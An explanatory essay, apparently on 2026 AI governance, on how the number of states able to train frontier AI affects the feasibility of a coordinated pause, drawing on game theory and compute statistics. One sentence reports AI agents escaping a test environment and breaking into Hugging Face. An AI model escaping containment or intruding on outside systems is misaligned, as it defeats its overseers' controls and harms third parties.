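# How the Number of States Able to Build Frontier AI Affects the Chances of a Coordinated Pause

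## What an AI pause is and how many states could break one

An AI pause is an agreed and verified halt to, or cap on, training AI models more capable than today's best, which are called "frontier" models. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop for six months. Such calls had little success (Dawn, 2026). In June 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, frontier development (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

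Many pause proposals assume that very few governments can get the huge quantity of specialised chips needed to train a leading AI model. The argument is that a pause is easier to negotiate and enforce when fewer governments can train one, because each of them would have to sign, has data centres that somebody must inspect, and could break the deal. On this reasoning, if only two states qualify now and ten will qualify later, negotiators should hurry.

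This argument is sensible, but it treats capable states as interchangeable. Two closely matched rivals might find a pause harder to accept than five states with one far ahead, and two states that cannot inspect each other's data centres might have more trouble pausing than a dozen that can. The number of states is therefore only one possible explanation for whether a pause succeeds. Others are the gap in capability between the states, what each stands to lose, and how well they can check on one another.

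### A pause, a compute cap and voluntary pacing

The simplest way to write a pause into a treaty is to limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke acknowledges that such a cap does not stop progress, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because better training data and algorithms keep improving the models trained within it. A cap is attractive because chips and power stations are physical things that inspectors can find, whereas nobody knows exactly how capable a model is until someone has built and tested it.

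Voluntary pacing, in which one company or state chooses to slow itself down, is much weaker. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounted. It did so after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Nobody else had to pause, and by early September OpenAI had released a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

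On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for something between the two in a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. They leave open whether anyone should use those tools to slow down. They want the tools because the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

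The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies later endorsed the text, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The petition had more than 1,300 signatories by 4 August, when the US congressman Gottheimer (2026) added his support in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. The signatories agree less than the list suggests. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but who signed because having a plan is better than panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in.

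The statement is also addressed only to the US government. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists Mistral AI of France among the signatories' employers, but no Chinese company. A pause would also need China's participation, which the signatories have left to American diplomats to secure.

### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Suppose two states can each pause or race, and each values the outcome at 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone, and 0 if it pauses alone. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, because it brings 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by pausing. This is called the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*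 (2026) applied the name to the companies, each of which would lose too much by slowing down alone.

The result depends on the scores, which are a guess about what governments believe. A government that expected an unchecked race to end in disaster even for the winner would not give racing alone a 4, and might rank it below a joint pause. Its best choice would then be to pause, as long as it trusted the other side to do the same.

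With more parties, the same difficulty becomes free-riding on a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. If ten farmers live behind a dyke, and each pays 100 a year to maintain it and avoids 300 in flood damage, all ten gain. But a farmer who expects the other nine to maintain the dyke does better still by not contributing. A state outside a pause is in the same position, since it benefits from the lower risk while its own firms go on training. The comparison somewhat understates the problem for AI, because one determined state might be enough to undo a pause, while one farmer who doesn't contribute rarely causes a flood.

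Verification covers the inspections, declarations and technical checks that show whether parties comply. It can depend on records from countries that do not build frontier AI. In 2024–25, for example, China's customs records showed $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's showed only $0.6 billion of exports. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, cites this gap as a sign that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Inspectors would need both countries' records to spot such a gap, even though Malaysia is nowhere near training a frontier model. A pause can therefore need help from considerably more governments than could break it.

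### Three different counts

When people ask how many states could break a pause, they count three different things: states that can train a model near the frontier now, states that hold large stocks of AI chips, and states that control something chipmakers cannot do without.

Only the first is a count of frontier-capable states, meaning states whose government or firms could train a model near the current frontier with chips and staff they control. If "near" means within about a year, there are two, the United States and China. Epoch AI finds that, on its own index of capabilities, American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023 and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

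The gap then seemed to close. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. In October Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026) put it three points behind the best American model. Six weeks later, after American companies had released several new models, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

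The lag also depends on what is tested. Kimi K3 beat American models at some coding tasks but scored 32.2 per cent on a set of cyberattack tests where leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Estimates of the lag should therefore not be much more precise than "some months behind". For a pause, the cyberattack score may matter more than the overall ranking, since a pause is meant to hold back dangerous abilities.

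Other countries also train large models. France has Mistral, South Korea has LG and Naver, and the United Arab Emirates has a state-backed institute that makes the Falcon models. These countries are far behind the United States and China in scale. Poleg's chart, with data to August 2026, shows those two accounting for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

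The second count, of chip stocks, is more lopsided. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China's share is 18 per cent by number of chips, but many of those chips are weaker models. China's share is higher in older estimates. A February 2026 summary by the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power*, lists 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China, under 5 for the European Union and about 5 for everyone else.

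These shares are less reassuring than they look, partly because some of China's stock is hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An inspector that uncertain about the initial stock would have trouble certifying compliance with a pause.

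The other problem is that even a small share of the world's AI chips is a large number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Five per cent of that is about 850,000, several times the roughly 200,000 chips in the cluster where the American company xAI trained Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025. Those chips now belong to many owners in many countries, though some middle powers have discussed pooling theirs.

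The third count includes different states. Taiwan has no frontier model and no large stock of AI chips, but its company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks this packaging as one of three critical components. South Korean firms make most of the memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China also counts because it has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. Taiwan and the Netherlands could not break a pause by building frontier AI themselves, at least not soon, but they could help other states enforce one or refuse to help.

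### The count moves with the threshold

Two states can build AI at the frontier of late 2026, but more could break a pause that set a lower limit. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes any model whose training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A run of that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which nearly any government and many universities could afford. The largest runs use more than a thousand times as much computation. A treaty that set its limit near 10²³ operations would have to account for dozens of capable states.

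A stricter cap keeps everyone further from dangerous systems, but more countries could break it, so more would have to be monitored.

The threshold also becomes easier to reach over time if it stays fixed. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country that now has a tenth of the compute needed to reach a fixed limit would get there in about two years just by keeping its present share of the world total.

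Better methods have the same effect because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) than Grok 4. It achieves comparable results on several benchmarks thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. It may not match Grok 4 on other benchmarks, and a small model can perform worse in use than its test results suggest. Still, a cap that prevents a country from reaching some capability this year may not do so in three years.

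States can also build on open-weight models, which Moonshot and others release for anyone to download and modify. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, according to Franzen, and that training was enough to lift it past GPT-6 Astra. A state that starts from a downloaded model can skip the most expensive stage of training. It would not have trained a frontier model from scratch, but a pause that didn't cover this kind of work would leave a large gap.

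Finke's scenario suggests how quickly a newcomer could appear. China and the members of NATO have signed a cap, and a state outside the agreement that had been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run as large as the cap allows. It still needs a data centre to house them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the quickest build of any frontier facility so far took about four. Finke therefore recommends that members give four months' notice before they withdraw, so that they can respond in time to stay ahead. The agreement would have 33 signatories, two of which can train at the frontier today.

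### Firms are not states

News coverage of the AI race tends to count companies, which gives a much higher number than counting states. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Those dozens would still count as one party to a treaty, because Beijing can order every lab on its territory to stop. Washington can do the same by law if Congress agrees, but no authority stands above both governments. Domestic regulation could therefore solve the problem of competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not between the United States and China.

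The number of AI firms affects how hard a pause is to enforce. More labs mean more sites to inspect, more staff who might move abroad and more lobbying against the agreement at home. But ownership of the hardware is more concentrated than the number of labs would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inspectors could learn a great deal from those companies' accounts.

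The location of a company or building is a poor guide to who controls it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which involves work done in Switzerland. Vietnam has four positions on its territory and one held by its own firms. They caution that neither kind of link establishes government control. Counting chips by location also misses rented compute. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, subject to some restrictions, but the owner of those chips can cut the customer off. This is why the definition of a frontier-capable state is based on control. Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and employs some of the best researchers in the field there, but Google owns the company and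 supplies the chips. Without those chips, Britain would have the staff to build a frontier model but far too little compute to train it.

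## Why cooperation gets harder as the number of parties grows

Large groups often fail to do things that would benefit all their members. The economist Mancur Olson published the best-known explanation in 1965 and later summed it up in *Collective Action* (Olson, 2008) with the example of an industry that has only two large firms. Both would gain equally from a tax break, so each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, which may be reason enough to lobby alone. Each firm's lobbying also visibly affects the other's profits, so they have reason to bargain. A member that acts for everyone gets only a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million, where nobody else would notice if it stopped.

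Cooperation also depends on how evenly the members share the benefit. Suppose a system for monitoring AI data centres costs 100 and is worth 300 in total to the states it protects. Two equal states would gain 150 each, so either would pay for the whole system if the other refused. Ten equal states would gain 30 each, so none would pay alone and they would have to negotiate. But if one of the ten gained 120 and the others 20 each, the big one would buy the system and the other nine would get it free. A group is usually called "privileged" when at least one member gains enough to act alone. Olson calls the unequal burden the "exploitation of the great by the small" and finds it in military alliances and international organisations.

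The United States or China could plausibly be large enough to benefit the whole group by paying for monitoring alone, or for safety research that it then publishes. A pause is harder for one state to achieve alone, because a state that stops training gains little safety while its rivals continue. The exception would be a state so far ahead that its own training was most of the danger.

Frontier-capable states are also too few for the extreme version of the argument to apply. Whether there are two or ten, each would care a great deal if another left a pause, and could respond. The theory doesn't predict whether bargaining will succeed in groups of that size. It explains why millions of consumers rarely organise, but gives much less reason to expect ten governments to fail where two would succeed.

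Not everyone who benefits from cooperation has to take part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a much smaller subgroup may gain from contributing even if the rest contribute nothing. That subgroup still has to solve its own collective action problem, and its members may resent the free-riders.

### What each extra party adds

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye gives three reasons why states find it harder to cooperate as their number grows.

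One reason is that finding out what everyone wants and agreeing on terms takes more work as the number of parties grows. Two states have one relationship to manage, five have ten and 20 have 190. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when two governments had to find a way out, with the summer of 1914, when several governments failed to find one. The comparison is suggestive, but the crises differed in many other ways. For example, both sides in 1962 knew that a war could destroy them, which must have made it easier to see their common interest.

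A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot tell whether others are complying, or is too weak at home to carry out its own policy. A state with a weak government may break an agreement that its leaders meant to keep. For example, a president could sign a pause while a military laboratory kept training models or a company moved its work to a rented data centre abroad. Inspectors would have trouble telling this apart from deliberate cheating.

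Finally, with more parties, it is harder to punish only the violator. If one of two parties breaks an agreement, the other can retaliate by breaking it too, which harms the violator. But if one of 20 states breaks a pause and the other 19 retaliate by resuming their own training, they also endanger each other. Oye sees the same problem in the alliances of 1914, when retaliating against one member amounted to retaliating against all. International institutions can help by organising penalties that affect only the violator, which for a pause might be tariffs or a cut-off of chips.

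States can simplify negotiations by including fewer parties. Oye thinks this often works for trade, since a country can open its markets to one partner and keep them closed to others. The gains are smaller, though, and excluded countries may try to undermine the deal. Limiting the number of parties works badly for an embargo on strategic technology, because a single supplier outside the agreement can sell the target what it needs. A pause is more like an embargo, because a frontier-capable state left out of the talks can still train models.

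In Oye's account, cooperation depends on the number of states, what each stands to gain or lose, and whether they expect to keep dealing with each other. If one government would rather race than have everyone pause, no bargain is possible, even between two states.

### Barrett's limit on the size of a treaty

In game theory, any number of players who interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future, because each can threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1997) explained why this result doesn't ensure cooperation in large treaties. He proved formally that only a "small" number of states can cooperate fully, but also showed that what counts as small varies enormously.

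The model has N identical states. In every round each one either cooperates or defects, and when z of them cooperate the payoffs are:

- defector: bz
- cooperator: −c + dz

If cooperating means pausing, c is what a state gives up by pausing, such as revenue and military advantage. For each state that pauses, a defector gains b in safety and a cooperator gains d. Barrett chooses values that make this a prisoner's dilemma in which the states together gain most if all cooperate.

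A threat to stop cooperating forever would deter cheating if states believed it, but it isn't credible. Once a state had cheated and the others had stopped cooperating, all of them would be better off starting again, and their diplomats could meet to arrange it. Barrett therefore requires that the punishing states, as a group, would want to carry out the punishment. Only then is the treaty self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it, given how the others would credibly respond.

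A milder rule called "Getting-Even" can pass this test. A state that has defected for one round must then cooperate for one round while all the others defect. During that round only one state is cooperating, so z is 1 and each punisher gets b. If the punishers let the matter drop and returned to full cooperation, each would get −c + dN. They prefer to punish only if

b ≥ −c + dN, which rearranges to N ≤ (b + c)/d.

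If b = 3, c = 4 and d = 3, full cooperation between two states gives each −4 + 6 = 2 per round. A state that cheats gets 3 in that round and −1 in the round of penance, for a total of 2 over two rounds, compared with 4 from cooperating in both. Its partner gets 3 from punishing and only 2 from forgiving, so the threat to punish is credible. With three states, full cooperation gives each −4 + 9 = 5. If one cheats, each of the other two gets 3 from punishing but 5 from forgiving. The agreement breaks down because each state knows the others would forgive it for cheating.

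Barrett works out the limit for three sets of numbers.

| b | c | d | (b + c)/d | Most states that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 149 | 1 | 150 | 150 |

The ratio must exceed 2 (one line of the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round) because the model assumes that a state still does better by defecting when one other state cooperates (b > −c + 2d). Two states can therefore always sustain full cooperation in this model, but three may be too many. This is the strongest theoretical support for agreeing on a pause while only two states can build frontier AI.

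The other rows are less encouraging than they look. The values in the second row satisfy Barrett's assumptions only if there are six or seven states, which is above the limit of four, so full cooperation always fails. The values in the third row satisfy them only if there are at least 150 states, which is also the limit, so full cooperation works only with exactly 150.

Some international lawyers argue that states keep the promises they make. Barrett tests whether this would solve the problem in a second version of the game, where states are free not to sign a treaty but always honour one they sign. With five states and the payoffs from the first row, only two sign. A lone signatory would get −1 by cooperating, so it doesn't. Two signatories get 2 each, and the three states outside get 6 each without doing anything. If one of those three joined, its payoff would fall from 6 to 5, so it stays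 out. If one of the two signatories left, the other would stop cooperating and everyone would get 0, so both stay in.

The treaty therefore has two members and three free-riders, although each of the five would get 11 if all cooperated. Perfect inspections would not fix this, because nobody is cheating. Similarly, good verification of a pause could make members trust each other and still leave a holdout (a state outside the agreement that can build frontier AI, or nearly can) with no reason to join.

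Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had reached a similar conclusion with two other models. In both, when many countries shared the resource, treaties could do little to improve on what those countries would do anyway.

### Why larger gains allow fewer members

In Barrett's model, states cooperate least when they have most to gain from cooperating. A higher d or a lower c raises the total value of full cooperation, N(−c + dN), but reduces the largest possible membership, (b + c)/d.

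With the payoffs in the table's first row, full cooperation among 150 states would give each of them −4 + 450 = 446, but only two can sustain cooperation. With the payoffs in the third row, full cooperation would give each state just 1, but all 150 can sustain it. This is because states must give up the benefits of cooperation for a while to punish a cheat, and when those benefits are huge they would rather overlook the cheating.

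Threatening to resume training is a weak deterrent against cheating if the case for a pause is right. Suppose governments believed that unrestrained training might kill millions of people. If one member were caught doing a forbidden training run and then apologised, the others would hardly want to spend a year training dangerous models to punish it. A member might therefore expect forgiveness and cheat in the first place.

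The weight this result deserves depends on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that all states are identical, which Barrett acknowledges is unrealistic, and the United States, China and any third frontier-capable state certainly wouldn't be. The second is that states can punish a violator only by ceasing to provide the shared benefit. Barrett notes that trade sanctions can deter free-riding where that threat cannot, as the ozone treaty shows. A coalition that could cut off a violator's chips or trade without restarting its own training would face a much looser limit than (b + c)/d.

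### Free-riding or a lack of assurance

In Barrett's model, the benefits of cooperation add up, as they do with cuts in pollution. Each state that joins adds the same amount, and if one leaves, the rest still get most of the benefit. That might describe AI if the danger comes mainly from the total amount of reckless training. But if a single state can undo a pause, the pause works only if every state able to build frontier AI takes part.

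A better comparison in that case may be the stag hunt, which Oye describes alongside the prisoner's dilemma. Hunters who have surrounded a stag will all eat well if everyone holds their position. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter eats a little, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. A hunter who trusts the others has no reason to leave, since a share of the stag is better than a rabbit, but one who doubts them will chase the rabbit. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each player will restrain itself if it is sure enough that the others will too.

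As in the earlier two-state example, whether AI is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether governments expect a race to end badly even for the winner. Governments that disagree about this might behave identically in a race, so outsiders can't easily tell which game they are playing.

In an assurance problem, the number of states still matters because it affects how confident each state can be that all the others will pause. Suppose a state gets 4 if everyone pauses, 0 if it pauses while another state races, and 2 if it races, whatever the others do. It should pause only if it thinks the chance that all the others will pause is above 50 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure of each of them, and treats their decisions as independent, a pause can include at most seven states. The chance that all the others comply is 53 per cent with seven states and 48 per cent with eight. If the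 state is 99 per cent sure of each one, the limit rises to 69 states.

Better verification can therefore offset the difficulty added by many extra members here. It couldn't in Barrett's treaty game, because states outside the treaty did better than members and had no fears that inspections could ease.

The problem of forgiving cheats also shrinks if one defector ruins the pause for everyone. The others then gain nothing by continuing to restrain themselves, so their threat to resume training is credible. But retaliation may come too late. Oye observes that a surprise attack can make a repeated game close to a single-round one, because it changes the options left for later rounds. Breakout, meaning a defection fast enough to gain a decisive lead before others can respond, could do the same in AI. A state that expects to win within a year won't be deterred by a threat to retaliate after that.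 Deterrence therefore depends on the response window, which is the time a compliant state has to detect a breakout and act before it succeeds.

When an agreement needs every state to join, each state can also demand something in return for joining. A state that knows the pause will collapse without it might ask for chips, money or territorial concessions. Each state could face one such demand if two states can build frontier AI, and nine if ten can. With ten, every government also has a reason to hold out for a better deal than the last one got. Even states that would all prefer a pause to a race could lose years to bargaining.

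### How the risk of defection compounds

If each member of a pause independently has a 5 per cent chance of defecting in any given year, the chance that none of N members defects that year is 0.95ᴺ. The chance of at least one defection is therefore 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is about 10 per cent for two states, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for 20.

Lengthening a pause raises the risk of defection just as adding states does. Two states that pause for ten years run the same 64 per cent risk of at least one defection as 20 states that pause for one. Over ten years, the risk is 92 per cent with five states, and defection is almost certain with 20. Anyone who argues that a pause is feasible with two states but hopeless with 20 should therefore say how long the pause is meant to last.

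The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. But for a pause among 20 states to be as safe as one between two, each state's yearly chance of defecting would have to be about ten times lower, or 0.5 per cent in this example.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Governments read the same news, fear the same rivals and learn about the same technical advances. A new training method that made cheating easier would tempt all of them at once. If the 20 states always defected in the same years, the chance of at least one defection would be 5 per cent a year, but all 20 would then defect together. If no two ever defected in the same year, their individual chances would add up to 100 per cent, and one state would defect every year. The 64 per cent figure, which assumes independence, therefore lies within a possible range of 5 to 100 per cent.

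One defection can also lead to others. If one state leaves because it suspects another of cheating, a third may follow because the first has left. More members mean more chances for a false alarm to start such a chain. The sum includes only the chance of a first defection, so it doesn't distinguish a single departure that the others can contain from a general collapse.

The calculation also wrongly treats every member as equally dangerous. The twentieth state to become frontier-capable will probably have fewer chips than the first two and need longer to break out. Some of the 20 might depend on the United States or China for chips or defence, and would risk losing that support by cheating. Adding a weaker or dependent state raises the chance that someone defects more than it raises the chance that a breakout succeeds.

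Verification makes a large difference for the same reason. If inspectors caught and stopped nine out of ten attempted defections, the yearly chance of a successful one among 20 states would be about 10 per cent, the same as for two states without inspections. Inspecting 20 countries that well would be much harder than inspecting two, and all 20 governments would have to allow it.

### Races with more than two teams

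If states don't agree to a pause, they are left with a race, so it matters how dangerous a race becomes as more parties enter. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the care the winner took, and if the AI isn't safe, disaster strikes everyone.

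Two other quantities affect the result. One is how widely skill can vary between teams, measured against the speed they can gain by cutting care. The other is enmity, which runs from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to build safe AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as disaster. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each then chooses a level of care equal to

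range of skill ÷ (number of teams × enmity),

or full care if that comes to more than 1.

When the skill range and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the care level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. An extra team makes each of the others less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking a risk and more reason to take one.

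In the same formula, the risk also depends on the enmity between teams and their range of skill. If enmity among the five teams fell from 1 to 0.25, the chance of disaster would drop from 80 per cent to 20, a bigger improvement than removing three of the teams. A wider range of skill would also lower the risk, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill mostly decides the winner. At a skill range of 4, five teams with an enmity of 1 would face a 20 per cent risk.

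Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind knows that taking slightly less care might put it ahead. This complicates verification, because inspections meant to check compliance might also reveal who is ahead. Inspectors could try to confirm that a data centre is under the cap without publishing how good its models are.

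The model is quite artificial. It has one race with one winner, the teams cannot negotiate, and a disaster can happen only when somebody wins. It bears only indirectly on whether a pause would hold, by describing what states would go back to if one failed. The more parties there are, the worse that would be, which gives each of them a better reason to keep the pause and also, by Barrett's logic, to forgive a violator.

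### When large coalitions hold together

Models like Barrett's led to a consensus among economists that treaties stay small unless little is at stake. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, argue that this depends on a hidden assumption about costs. They study a game in which identical countries first decide whether to join a pollution treaty. Members then choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

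A country that joins the coalition must raise its effort from the outsiders' level to the members' level, which on its own leaves it worse off. In return, all the members increase their effort a little further, because the larger coalition takes one more country's interests into account. Joining is worthwhile if the country gains more from this further increase than it loses from its own initial one.

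Earlier studies had all assumed that each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and that this increase never slows down. Karp and Simon prove that under that assumption, a stable treaty never has more than three members if benefits grow in proportion to total effort. In the simplest case, where the cost of each extra unit rises at a constant rate, it always has exactly three. Their formula implies that those three capture 45 per cent of the possible gains when there are five countries, 12 per cent when there are ten and 3 per cent when there are 20.

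The limit on treaty size disappears if the cost of further effort levels off at some point. A new member can then cause a large jump in everyone's effort, which makes joining much more attractive. Karp and Simon show that a stable treaty can then include any number of states, even all of them, and capture large gains. Their example is electricity. Replacing coal with gas and replacing it with solar have different costs per unit of pollution avoided, so an economy that can mix the two may have the kind of uneven cost curve that supports a large treaty.

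The burden of pausing AI might level off if the most painful steps are admitting inspectors and giving up the hope of a decisive lead. Once a state had accepted those, a stricter cap might add little to the burden. But each tightening could equally hurt more than the last, as the cap began to affect medicine, industry and defence. Nobody has measured this, and Karp and Simon's examples show that small changes in the numbers can decide whether a large coalition is stable. The examples establish that a large treaty with large gains is possible. Karp and Simon also cite three laboratory studies of the simplest participation game, which gave moderate support to the older prediction that few players join.

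Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, model one dominant state and a number of smaller states of various sizes. The dominant state decides how much effort coalition members must make. The requirement is the same for every member, but a bigger state's effort achieves more. States that refuse to join still benefit from the results. If a member cheats, the others stop contributing for several rounds and then start again.

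Demanding more of members drives small states out, because their own contribution makes little difference to them and the effort is a heavy burden. The dominant state therefore has to choose between a broad coalition that does little and a narrow one that does more. To see which it would choose, Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of international systems, varying the dominant state's size from about a third to a half of the combined size of all the other states.

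In systems with many small states, participation was broader but commitments were shallower when the dominant state was weaker. The coalition contained 44 per cent of the other states' combined size when the dominant state was at its weakest and 32 per cent when it was at its strongest. The effort demanded was 1.80 on the model's scale in the first case and 2.86 in the second. The chances of a pause may therefore not simply get worse as American dominance fades, because a weaker United States might ask for less and get more states to sign.

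The same simulations give some support to the view that fewer parties are better. Cooperation was wider and deeper in systems with fewer and larger states, where coalitions contained 54 to 62 per cent of the others' combined size and made efforts between 5.04 and 7.40. However, the systems with many small states had up to 18 of them, while those with fewer, more evenly sized states had as few as ten. Number and size therefore changed together, and the results cannot show which made the difference. Stone and colleagues mostly explain it by size, since the dominant state no longer has to keep its demands low enough for very small members.

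A shallow commitment may also achieve less for AI than for trade or pollution. A modest tariff cut still brings some benefit, but a pause with a cap too high to prevent dangerous training might bring very little, however many states signed it.

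## A pause between two states: the United States and China in a formal model

In Barrett's model, two identical states can always sustain full cooperation, and each learns of the other's cheating as soon as a round ends. The United States and China are not identical, and either could train a forbidden model for months before the other noticed. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a pause between two unequal rivals that can cheat in secret. Under its main assumptions, an agreement can last about a year and a half, but it may never start if the rivals are more closely matched.

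The model tests Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposed in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve at a controlled pace, pause in 2035 when it matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040.

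Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the plan would work. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and they estimate that a state hiding the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. They think China would sign because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie.

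Other countries join later, which is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary according to the blog post, since no third country can do much with AI. Kokotajlo gives them a larger role in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), where he says the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The planners put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

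### Why a six-month lead lasts a year

In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion. Diffusion is whatever the follower picks up from the leader, for example by copying algorithms or training on the output of the leader's models. It closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

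Suppose the gap is 30 units and the follower advances five units a month, one from its own research and four from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at a constant speed, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 15 units, diffusion adds only two units a month, and near the end the follower advances almost entirely through its own research.

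The full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and AI gets better at AI research. Gan fits it to two guesses from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The model matches these guesses only if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The average lag of seven months reported by Epoch AI supports the first guess, but the second is untested because no leader has ever halted.

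A leader that pauses alone therefore has 12 months before the follower overtakes it. A joint pause can last longer. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both states race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and 7 per cent if both pause for 24 months. Those figures assume that the danger ends when the first state reaches the most advanced AI in the model. If the other state's development stays dangerous after that, the chance of catastrophe is 79 per cent even with a 24-month joint pause.

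### What would stop either side from cheating

Each government either pauses or advances. Before the cost of monitoring, their payoffs are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

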